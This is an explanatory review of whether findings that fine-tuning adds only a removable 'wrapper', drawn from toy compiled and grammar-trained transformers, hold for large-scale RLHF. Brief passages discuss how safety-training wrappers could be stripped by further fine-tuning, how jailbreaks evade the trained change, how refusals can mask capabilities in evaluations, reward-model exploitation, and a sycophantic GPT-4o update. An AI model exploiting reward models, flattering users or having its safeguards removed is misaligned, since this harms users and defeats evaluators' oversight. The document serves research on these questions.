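# Do toy-task findings about fine-tuning hold for large-scale RLHF?

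## What the wrapper claim says about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained neural network further on a smaller, more specific dataset or reward. It turns a general language model, which continues whatever text it receives, into a chatbot that answers questions, writes code when asked and declines some requests. Its effect inside the model is less clear. A model that stops giving instructions for a weapon may have lost the information, or it may have kept it and learned not to output it.

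In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned very small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) on artificial tasks and examined how their internals changed. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of them that is easy to remove. This finding may not carry over to the models people use, which go through much longer and more varied training, a large part of it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

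### From pretraining to RLHF

A language model begins with pretraining. Developers train a network on a huge quantity of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it better predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The result is called a base model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the output of a base model with that of a model trained further. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had later training, supplies only Bush and the dates of his two terms.

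Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. Its simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same loss function as in pretraining. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is one or two orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, Lambert gives a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues define fine-tuning as continued training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate often one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average. These small updates may partly explain why they find that fine-tuning changes models only slightly.

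RLHF works from comparisons instead of model answers. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model with a small scoring layer on top, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard assumption is that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ on prompt x with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm then samples answers from the language model, scores them and shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to maximize is

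E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

π is the model in training, represented as a probability distribution over answers (called a policy in reinforcement learning), and π₀ is the model it started from, most often the supervised fine-tuned one. The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), also over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows when π gives high probability to answers that are unlikely under π₀. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the coefficient β as the price of moving away from the starting model.

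The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for penalizing movement, which is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert's examples include answers that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the penalty preserves variety in the answers and keeps the optimization problem well-posed.

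The objective has an exact solution, and it bears directly on the wrapper question:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal RLHF model takes the starting model's distribution and reweights it by reward. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5 the optimum raises B to about 45%. With β = 0.1 it raises B above 99.9%.

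This formula doesn't prove that RLHF only redistributes what was already there, because reweighting can produce changes that any user would call a new behaviour. At β = 0.1, an answer with a starting probability of one in a billion needs a reward only about 2.1 higher to become as likely as an answer that was nearly certain. The formula also describes only output probabilities and doesn't specify how the network produces them. A network could reach the same distribution through a small adjustment near the output or by extensively rebuilding its middle layers. Real training algorithms also only approximate the optimum.

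Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Turning the formula around expresses the reward through the policy: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Substituting that into the preference probability gives a loss for each pair of a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

−log σ( β · log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ).

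The DPO loss falls as the chosen answer's probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, with both measured against the starting model. DPO doesn't require sampling from the model, so developers can run it much like supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the sampling but replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against unit tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward is harder to exploit than a learned one, and Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models therefore drop the KL penalty to let the model explore further. He also reports that training makes hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems, compared with one or two in ordinary instruction tuning. Both practices differ from the short,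 cautious updates in the definition that Jain and colleagues use.

Supervised and reinforcement learning also differ in a way that could affect what survives training. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model toward text that somebody else wrote, even if the model assigns that text a low probability, while reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model produced. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of old skills closely tracked the KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96), and reinforcement learning reached solutions closer to that model. If that holds generally, RLHF should preserve old abilities better than supervised training, but this would not show that the changes RLHF makes are thin or easy to remove.

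In practice, developers combine these methods. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, in three steps: supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, reward modelling on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and RLHF in the strict sense is one part of a larger post-training programme. People still call the whole programme "RLHF", which makes it easy to apply a result about one method to another without noticing.

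### Looking inside a transformer

A transformer processes text in layers, and the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field that studies such internals, give the arithmetic. Leaving out some normalization, each layer takes the stream h and adds two things to it:

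new h = h + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP).

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, they can move information about a noun to the position of a pronoun that refers to it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately, transforming features and often retrieving facts. The model's activations are the numbers that appear in the stream and in these components as the model runs.

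Layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it, so a wrapper could be a late layer that cancels or redirects an earlier layer's contribution without any change to the earlier layer. The earlier layer's result would still be in the stream at the layers between them.

One tool researchers use is the probe, a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict a passage's sentiment from the activations at layer 10, that layer contains the information in an accessible form. The model may not use that information, though, and Barez and colleagues class probing as correlational unless an intervention backs it up. A probe may also learn the task itself from more basic information in the activations, so careful studies compare it with a probe on a model that never had the ability.

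Pruning is an intervention in which researchers set chosen weights or neurons to zero and watch what the model does, usually to find out which parts a behaviour depends on. Jain and colleagues instead search a fine-tuned model for the few parts whose deletion most improves its performance on the old task. In activation patching, a gentler intervention, the experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output shifts towards that of the first run. Patching also works between a base model and its fine-tuned version if they share an architecture, and then it tests whether the changed component accounts for the changed behaviour.

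A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit explains the model by the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces on its own. Even when a circuit scores high, the network may contain other routes. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness first among the limits of this kind of analysis, since an experimenter can find one real causal pathway and miss others that do the same job.

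Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, an attempt to find better units, are small networks that learn to rebuild an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where D is the dictionary and most entries of z are zero. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can name. A crosscoder extends this method to several layers or to two models at once. Researchers train one jointly on a base model and its fine-tuned version, and directions that are active in only one of the two are candidates for what fine-tuning added or removed. However, Barez and colleagues warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may be non-causal or illusory, and crosscoders share much of that risk.

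### Capability, relevance and wrapper, exactly

"The model still has the ability" can mean almost anything, so Jain and colleagues define it. They treat an input x as a pair (i, d). The identifier i settles which task the model should perform, much as the opening words of a prompt do, and d is the material to perform it on. A capability is a function f from materials to answers. A model M with L layers possesses the capability if, for every input x with the right identifier, there is some layer l ≤ L at which

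Readₗ(M(x)) = f(d),

where Readₗ is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations at that layer. In plainer words, the right answer has to be present somewhere inside the model in a form that a linear probe could pick up.

The definition deliberately allows a model to have a capability that it never displays, which is the situation the wrapper claim describes. It also ties each capability to a range of inputs. Jain and colleagues give the comparison of an 8-bit adder, which can add only numbers of up to eight bits. A language model may likewise recognize sentiment in one language and fail in another. Taken literally, the definition is very strict, since one wrong answer within the range disqualifies the model. Jain and colleagues call it idealized and do not expect every capability of a pretrained model to meet it, but they consider it fairly representative of their own artificial tasks.

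Next comes relevance. Suppose fine-tuning on a small dataset can turn f into g∘f, meaning "apply f, then apply g to the result", and suppose g∘f gets every fine-tuning example right. If it is also right on the whole task from which those examples came, the capability f is strongly relevant. If it is right only on the examples, thanks to some coincidence in them, f is weakly relevant. The paper's illustration is the task of continuing a passage in keeping with its narrative. Recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant to that. Spotting negation words is weakly relevant: words like "not" often turn up in negative reviews, so a model that merely spots them could do well on a small dataset and then stumble over "not bad at all". (In the counting experiments the coincidence is cruder still, and g only has to add a constant.)

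The paper reports that when only a weakly relevant capability was available, it was often possible to identify specific neurons or layers in the second half of the model that seemed to implement g. In those cases, the paper calls g a wrapper and g∘f a wrapped capability. It describes the capability as "revived" if removing the wrapper, or training the model to forget it, restores good performance on the original task.

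The strict definition is narrower than the slogan. It applies only to weakly relevant capabilities, and only when someone has found the components. The same paper's summary of findings uses "wrapper" more broadly, for the transformed portion whenever any relevant capability was present. People use both definitions, and a study can support one without bearing on the other.

The strength of the claim that a fine-tuned model computes g∘f also depends heavily on f. In a counting task, f returns a single number, and g can do little more than add to it or rescale it, so finding that the model computes g∘f is informative. If f is instead something like "represent the meaning of this paragraph", its output retains nearly everything about the input, and g could do almost anything with it, including a great deal of new computation. The claim is then close to trivially true. For large language models,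 the substance of the wrapper claim is therefore that g is small and sits in a few places, which is not part of the formula.

### What else fine-tuning could do

Jain and colleagues compare the wrapper account with two alternatives. Fine-tuning might delete the old capability, or it might amplify the use of another capability the model already had. A fourth possibility is that fine-tuning creates a new mechanism, one that the pretrained model did not contain in any form. These accounts give different explanations of a model that has learned to refuse questions about explosives. On the wrapper account, the model still works out the answer, or enough of it, and a late adjustment diverts the output into a refusal. Under deletion, the model has lost its knowledge of the chemistry. Under amplification, that knowledge is intact but unused, and the model draws much more readily on a tendency to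 refuse politely that it learned from pretraining text. Under the fourth account, training has built a detector of dangerous requests where there was none.

These accounts lead to different expectations for the tools described above.

| What fine-tuning did | Probe for the old capability | Removing a few components | Retraining on the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a wrapper | Still succeeds | Old behaviour returns | Much faster than for a model that never had the capability |
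| Deleted the capability | Falls to the level of a model that never had it | Nothing returns | No faster than for such a model |
| Amplified another existing capability | Still succeeds | Depends on how concentrated the change is | Fast |
| Built a new mechanism | Could go either way | May disable the new behaviour | Could go either way |

Fine-tuning can add a new mechanism while leaving an old capability intact, so evidence that the old capability persists does not rule out a new one. The framework of Jain and colleagues is not designed to detect such additions. They motivate relevance by assuming that a model pretrained on a very large corpus is unlikely to lack *any* capability relevant to the new task. This assumption is plausible for instruction-following, but for long reinforcement learning on hard mathematics it is close to what researchers dispute, which is whether training elicits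 existing capabilities or creates new ones.

The wrapper claim resembles a better-known view that supervised fine-tuning mainly draws out pretrained abilities and adds little knowledge. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this view the "Surface Alignment Hypothesis". Its supporters point out that about 1,000 examples can be enough to produce a well-behaved assistant, and that fine-tuning mostly changes the output probabilities of stylistic tokens. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general account, because base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning start to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher across a range of reasoning tests. He would keep the "elicitation" picture only for lighter training recipes.

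Lambert's argument is mostly about outputs and data, while the wrapper claim is about what happens inside the model. A large change in test scores might come from a small internal change, and a change only in style might involve small edits to every layer. Lambert's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that the wrapper claim holds at scale, but it doesn't refute the claim.

### Four claims in one

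The wrapper claim combines four claims, and an experiment can test each separately. Much of the confusion about wrappers comes from treating them as one.

Persistence is the claim that the old capability is still there after fine-tuning, in the sense defined above. Probes provide the most direct evidence about this claim.

Localization is the claim that fine-tuning changes only a small part of the network. Pruning, patching and circuit analysis provide evidence about this. Localization is independent of persistence, because a small change to every weight could suppress an ability without destroying it, while a change to one crucial component could destroy an ability permanently.

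Revival is the claim that the suppressed behaviour returns after a few training steps, or after the removal of a few components. The usual test is reverse fine-tuning, in which researchers train the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measure how quickly it recovers. That speed should be compared with the learning speed of a similar model that never had the capability, because a network with generally useful features may learn any related task quickly, even a new one. If the comparison model learns just as fast, the quick recovery shows only that the task is easy to learn.

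The typicality claim is that fine-tuning usually does all this. According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning "rarely" alters capabilities, and the model "typically" learns a wrapper.

One careful experiment can establish persistence, localization and revival, at least for the model and task it studies, because these are existence claims and need only one instance. Typicality is a claim about frequency, so no single experiment can establish or refute it. Testing it requires counting how often the pattern occurs in a collection of fine-tuning runs that resembles the runs people actually perform. Adding more toy experiments does not make a collection representative if every one is small, uses a low learning rate and has the relevant old capability built in by the experimenter.

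Jain and colleagues are more careful on this point than the abstract suggests. They write that synthetic studies, including their own, are meant to develop concrete hypotheses that others can test, and not necessarily to explain accurately how large language models succeed. The paper clearly provides such a hypothesis, but it would be a mistake to treat that hypothesis as already tested.

### Why the setting matters

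External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. An experiment can be flawless on its own terms and still have little of it, because the thing that produced the result may be absent elsewhere. Here the settings differ in the size of the model, the breadth of the data, and the method and length of training, and any of these could matter. (What would justify the leap from small to large is a question in its own right.)

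The problem also arises with real language models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examines Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and acknowledges in its limitations section that the patterns may not hold for other architectures, sizes or fine-tuning regimes. Barez and colleagues give a general reason for such caution. There is fair evidence that different networks learn similar algorithms, but much weaker evidence that they learn the same internal representations. If only the algorithms recur, even a complete account of one model may not describe another.

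Jain and colleagues warn that if safety training produces a wrapper, practitioners can remove it by accident when they fine-tune the model on a seemingly unrelated task. A company that adapts an open model for customer service would then weaken the model's refusals unintentionally, and someone who wanted to weaken them could do so easily. A follow-up paper, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), reports that several safety methods change a model's MLP weights only minimally, and that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round the training, work because they don't trigger this change.

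The wrapper claim also affects how to interpret test results. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for help with a pathogen and gets nothing useful. If fine-tuning deletes capabilities, this is decent evidence that the model cannot help. If fine-tuning only wraps them, the test has measured the wrapper, and the model may still be able to help. Barez and colleagues make the general point that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

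Other people would welcome wrappers, because post-training sometimes goes wrong. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users to the point of endorsing one who claimed to be a god. A developer who still has the previous version can go back to it. It is harder to remove one bad habit while keeping everything else the update taught, or to fix a model without having the earlier version. A developer in either position would hope that the change was thin, localized, and removable.

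Lambert writes from experience that models that have already been through heavy post-training can be much harder to change, for instance to stop them from refusing harmless requests, and that it is often better to start again from the base model. He offers no measurements, and his remark does not strictly contradict the warning about safety training, since removing all refusals is a cruder job than removing only the mistaken ones. But if post-training were usually a thin layer on top, starting again from the base model would seldom be worth the trouble.

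## Compiled transformers taught to count a different letter

To show that fine-tuning left an ability in place, an experimenter has to know that the model already had the ability and how it worked inside the model. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote the ability into the weights using Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer without any training.

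### From program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021. Every RASP variable holds one value for each position in the text. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, for example a 1 where the letter is "a" and a 0 everywhere else. For each position, a select-aggregate operation selects a set of positions and averages their values. MLP layers can compute the elementwise operations and attention heads can do the selecting and averaging, so a RASP program translates fairly directly into a transformer.

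Tracr first traces the program into a graph of operations and lists every value each variable could take. It then turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts. It assigns these parts to layers and gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

The program that Jain and colleagues compiled counts the a's in a string. It marks each a with a 1, counts the marked positions and copies the count to the output. Counting takes a trick, because an attention head can only average. One position in the string (the second, as they wrote the program) spreads its attention evenly over all the a's and a special marker at the start of the text. The head reads a 1 from the marker and a 0 from each a. With w a's the average is therefore

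x = 1/(1 + w),

and the next MLP recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. Three a's give x = 1/4, and the MLP turns that into 3.

The compiled model has three blocks, each with a single attention head and a two-layer MLP. It uses no normalization and is about as small as a transformer can be while still running the program.

### Teaching it to count b

Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count b's in random strings of the first nine letters of the alphabet. They trained it for 10,000 steps of 96 strings each, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and tried four learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, which made training unstable, so they added a little random noise to the weights before training.

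In some runs, the training strings were deliberately built with a fixed difference between the number of b's and the number of a's. Suppose every string has one more b than a. The model can then reach a perfect training score by counting the a's and adding 1, without counting the b's. A string with three a's and seven b's exposes this shortcut, because the model answers 4 instead of 7.

The table shows how often the fine-tuned model counted b correctly, as a percentage of test strings.

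| Learning rate | Trained and tested without the coincidence | Trained and tested with it | Trained with it, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 28.7 | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻³ | 27.2 | 94.3 | 2.2 |
| 10⁻² | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻¹ | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 |

When the coincidence held in every training string, the model took the shortcut at every learning rate. Without the coincidence, it learned to count b properly at the two higher rates and failed at the two lower ones. At a rate of 10⁻², a model trained with the coincidence in 80% of strings still counted b correctly on 97% of strings without it, but this fell to 39% when the coincidence was in 90% of training strings. At 10⁻³, a model trained with the coincidence in only half the strings counted b correctly on just 2.3% of strings without it. The model therefore takes the shortcut when the coincidence holds in nearly all training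 strings or the learning rate is low.

Attention maps, which plot how much each position draws on every other, fit these scores. After training with the coincidence, the model still attended to the a's and hardly at all to the b's. Without the coincidence, a model trained at 10⁻³ also still attended to the a's, which explains why it failed. At 10⁻², the model attended to both the a's and the b's, and at 10⁻¹, training distorted the original pattern.

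The run at 10⁻² without the coincidence fits poorly with a general claim about wrappers. The compiled model had no procedure for counting b's, and fine-tuning gave it one while leaving much of its procedure for counting a's intact. This supports persistence, but the training added a new mechanism rather than a thin adjustment to the count of a's.

The best evidence for a wrapper comes from pruning. In models trained with the coincidence at 10⁻² or 10⁻³, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. Jain and colleagues checked that the pruned model still gave varied answers, since a model that always gave one common answer could score deceptively well.

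After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻², reverse fine-tuning on the original task quickly restored the ability to count a's at a rate of only 10⁻⁴. A comparison model that could already count b's but had never counted a's needed a rate of 10⁻² to learn the task, and took longer. After fine-tuning at 10⁻¹, the ability did not return, because the largest updates had destroyed it.

It is hard to say which of these learning rates corresponds to ordinary fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues define fine-tuning by a rate well below the one used in pretraining, but a compiled model has had no pretraining. They call 10⁻¹ "large" and 10⁻³ "small" based on a general heuristic about common practice. The learning rate affects the outcome more than anything else in the experiment except the coincidence, and the values used here have no direct equivalent in a language model's training.

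### Finding the fifth-largest letter

The second compiled task is to find the fifth-largest letter in a string without repeats, where a counts as the largest. Given b, d, a, f, h, m, x, p, q and n, the answer is h. The program ranks the letters in the first block, and the third block reads out the one ranked fifth. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model to return the letter at a different rank. The new task can use the same ranking, so in principle only the readout has to change.

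At 10⁻⁴, the ranking step stayed intact, the readout moved, and the model got 91% of strings right when trained without a planted coincidence. This is a good example of fine-tuning that reuses an existing ability. At 10⁻³ and 10⁻², training damaged the ranking step, and accuracy fell to 29% and 53%, respectively.

Jain and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the damaged ranking, but that does not explain why the run at 10⁻¹, which also distorted the ranking, scored 99%. That model had presumably learned another way to do the task, though not a fully general one, since it scored only 35% on strings that had the coincidence.

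The learning rate at which fine-tuning does damage also differs between the two tasks. The a-counting head survived training at 10⁻², while the ranking step was already damaged at 10⁻³. Even within one family of tiny models, then, the range of learning rates over which "fine-tuning rarely alters capabilities" is true depends on the program.

### How much the compiler builds in

The single-weight result is the most striking evidence for localization here, but also the easiest to doubt, because Tracr keeps every variable in separate dimensions and leaves most weights at zero. In one example from Lindner and colleagues, a model that tracks the fraction of x's so far has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one marks the x's and one holds the answer. In a network like this, a count passes through very few weights on its way to the output, so there are few places where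 fine-tuning could adjust it.

Gradient descent reinforces the effect. A weight's gradient is the activation entering it multiplied by the error signal at its output, so a weight whose input is always zero never changes. The added noise alters this only slightly. The choice of optimizer also favours localized changes. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas the adaptive optimizers common in language-model training rescale the steps so that weights with small gradients can move nearly as far as the rest. Jain and colleagues avoided adaptive optimizers because they made the sparse models especially unstable. One would therefore expect a localized change from this starting point whether or not fine-tuning favours such changes in general, though this does not prove that the wrapper was an artefact.

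Trained networks are organized much less cleanly than compiled ones. They appear to rely on superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. Changing the weights that carry one feature can then disturb several others.

Lindner and colleagues tried to bring their compiled models closer to this condition by compressing the residual stream with a learned projection. They reduced the x-tracking model from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy, and found that a version with 8 no longer represented the letters the program did not need. Compressing an a-counter would probably remove b in the same way, and fine-tuning would have to restore b before the model could count it. The uncompressed model already represents b in its own unused dimension.

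A second compression experiment, on a program that sorts numbers, is more troubling for anyone who wants compiled models to be realistic while their mechanism stays known. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. It seemed to encode each number's destination differently from the original, even though Lindner and colleagues had trained only the projection and had explicitly rewarded it for matching the original layer by layer.

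They write that compiled models will always be simpler than real ones and that results "do not necessarily generalise". They recommend treating success on a compiled model as a minimum bar for an interpretability tool.

The artificial weights could also make abilities look more fragile than they are. A compiled model has only one copy of each step, so damaging the ranking block destroys the ability. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* that language models sometimes have backup components that become active when an experimenter disables another. The artificial weights fairly clearly bias results toward localization, but they could bias results on persistence in either direction.

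### More natural weights since 2024

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to make the weights more realistic. They point out that compressing a Tracr model leaves its all-zero components in place, and they train new transformers instead. During training, they run the program and the network side by side, swap in an activation from another input at the matching place in each, and train the network to give the same answer as the program. They also penalize the network if swapping the activation of a component outside the intended circuit changes its answer. The collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

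These models would be a better starting point for the b-counting experiment, but they would not settle the question of locality. The penalty forces the whole computation into attention heads and MLPs that the experimenters chose, so the computation is still localized by design, though to whole components rather than a single weight. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models are very small and that each runs only one algorithm. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained models in which several circuits share an MLP, hoping to produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, but did not test whether such neurons had appeared.

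Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, later applied the same training method to 30 more compiled programs, but only 8 of the resulting models passed a check that the network reproduced the program.

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2-large, a pretrained language model, to count x's while aligning its residual stream with that of a compiled counter. The model got 99.2% of ordinary test strings right, but only 2.8% when the strings were three times as long and 4.6% when the other letter changed from y to z. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as badly on those two tests. A counter that gradient descent puts into a pretrained model can be much less general than the exact function that Tracr compiles, and it is less clear what it would mean for later training to leave such an ability intact.

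Attempts to turn weights back into programs show the same gap. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network that read Tracr weights and recovered the exact source program in over 30% of cases and an equivalent one in over 70%. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports that its method could not translate some ordinarily trained transformers at all, even on inputs they handled well.

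### What a known mechanism is good for

Compiled models let researchers test circuit-finding methods against known circuits. According to Tan and colleagues, there is still no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so there is no correct answer to check a method's result against. Two methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, had looked about equally good on circuits that people had worked out by hand, but ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004) on Gupta and colleagues' models, which have known circuits.

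In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) also used hand-written programs. They wrote six that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 varied models of each. Their method for deciding whether two networks run the same algorithm passed its test on these models, and they then applied it to GPT-2 and the Pythia language models.

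Jain and colleagues get the same benefit because they knew before fine-tuning which head counted the a's. When that head still attends to a's in a model that now answers questions about b's, there is little doubt that the original counting mechanism has survived. Their experiment shows that gradient descent can leave a working mechanism in place and learn a small correction on top of it, and that a high enough learning rate can damage the mechanism beyond quick revival. A model with only one copy of each step may be unusually easy to damage, though.

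Jain and colleagues also ran the counting task on a model that had learned to count from data, using strings from an artificial grammar. This avoids the problem of a hand-written starting point.

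## Small models trained on artificial grammars and children's stories

Jain and colleagues repeated the switch from counting a's to counting b's in small transformers trained by gradient descent to count. They then used larger models that write children's stories, the closest their study comes to ordinary language.

### Text from a grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for growing strings from a single starting symbol, the root. Each rule replaces one abstract symbol with a short sequence of others, and the process stops when only ordinary letters remain. In a probabilistic grammar every rule also has a probability. Here is a tiny one, in which each symbol has two rules and each rule has a probability of one half:

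- root → X Y, or root → Y X X
- X → a b, or X → c a a
- Y → b b, or Y → a c

Suppose the root becomes X Y, then X becomes c a a and Y becomes b b. The string is "caabb", and its probability is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

Such grammars can link symbols any distance apart, which simpler random text generators cannot do (*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, 2025). Jain and colleagues took their rules from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which designed grammars to produce strings that are hundreds of letters long and hard to parse even for someone who knows the rules. A model the size of GPT-2 learned to write valid strings, and linear probes could recover the hidden tree of symbols from its activations almost perfectly, although the tree never appeared in the training text.

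For the fine-tuning experiments, Jain and colleagues cut a random stretch of 250 letters from each string. Counting the b's in a string does not require parsing it, so the grammar mostly gives the network something else to learn. Pretraining teaches the network to predict every token, including the letters of the text itself, so the network has to perform other computations alongside the count, unlike a compiled model.

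### A counter that learned from data

The network is a version of minGPT, a small open-source transformer, with about 3 million parameters in 6 blocks. Each training example opens with one token for the task and another for the letter the task concerns. The text follows, and then the answer. The five pretraining tasks were to

- count a letter in the last 40 positions,
- count a pair such as "aa" in the same stretch,
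- find how far from the end the sixth occurrence of a letter lies,
- do the same for a pair, and
- name the letter 40 positions from the end.

The main variable is the share of pretraining examples in which the task was to count b's, the later fine-tuning target. This share was 0.001, 0.1 or 0.3, and most of the other examples were about counting a's. After 200,000 steps, all three models counted a's almost perfectly. The model with a share of 0.001 counted b's correctly on only 27% of strings, while the other two did so on 99.9%.

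Jain and colleagues use this share to set how relevant the model's pretrained capabilities are to the new task. At 0.001, the main ability the model brings to the new task is counting a's, which is only weakly relevant. At 0.1 or 0.3, it has a strongly relevant capability. But a model with that capability can already do the "new" task before fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show how fine-tuning builds on a useful but incomplete skill. Capability also depends on the length of pretraining. After only 50,000 pretraining steps, the model with a share of 0.1 counted b's correctly just 16% of the time.

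Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the models only to count b's, for 10,000 steps of 96 examples each. Depending on the run, 0, 50, 80 or 100% of the training strings had exactly one more b than a, the same kind of coincidence as in the compiled experiment. The learning rate was 10⁻³ in pretraining and either 10⁻⁵ ("medium") or 10⁻⁶ ("small") in the main fine-tuning experiments. An appendix adds fine-tuning runs at 10⁻⁴.

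At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and without the coincidence in the training strings, the weakly relevant model learned to count b's, with 99.8% accuracy on test strings, while its accuracy on a's fell from 100% to 10%. When every training string had the coincidence, it scored 100% on b's in test strings that shared it and 0% in strings that didn't. This looks like the shortcut from the compiled models, but the model may not be doing exactly "count the a's and add 1". If it did only that, it would never give the right number of a's, but it still did so on 17.5% of the strings without the coincidence.

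With a share of 0.3 and no coincidence, the model kept 97.5% of its accuracy on a's, so it had lost little that could be revived. When every training string had the coincidence, the model's accuracy on b's in strings without it fell from 99.9% to 20%, even though the model could already count b's and so could answer its training examples correctly. Jain and colleagues conclude that enough pretraining on b lets a model avoid the shortcut. Their figures support this when up to 80% of the training strings have the coincidence, but not when all of them do.

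### Finding the old count

To look for a wrapper, Jain and colleagues deleted the neurons that most hindered the old task. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by approximately

−w · ∂L/∂w,

so they computed L on the task of counting a's and removed the neurons for which the product of weight and gradient was largest. A neuron here means one row of a weight matrix. Removing 5 to 15 of them restored the ability to count a's in weakly relevant models fine-tuned at a small learning rate, and accuracy on b's fell at the same time. With the usual layer widths, a network of this shape has around 10,000 such rows.

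This is better evidence for localization than the single weight in the compiled model, because nothing in the design forced the count into a few places. The method searches for the deletions that help the old task most, so it would be useful to run the same search on a model that had never counted a's. Still, it's hard to see how deleting 15 rows could create an accurate counter. The result shows that a few neurons were enough to block the old behaviour, but fine-tuning may also have made many small changes elsewhere that had little effect on either count.

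The probes give more direct evidence that the pretrained capability persists. Jain and colleagues trained a linear layer on the output of each block, at the position where the answer was due, to predict the number of a's. In most conditions, the probes recovered the number about as accurately as in the pretrained model, and at similar depths. Accuracy dropped noticeably only when the pretrained capability was weakly relevant to the fine-tuning task and the learning rate was 10⁻⁵. This exception is awkward for the wrapper claim, which is specifically about weakly relevant capabilities.

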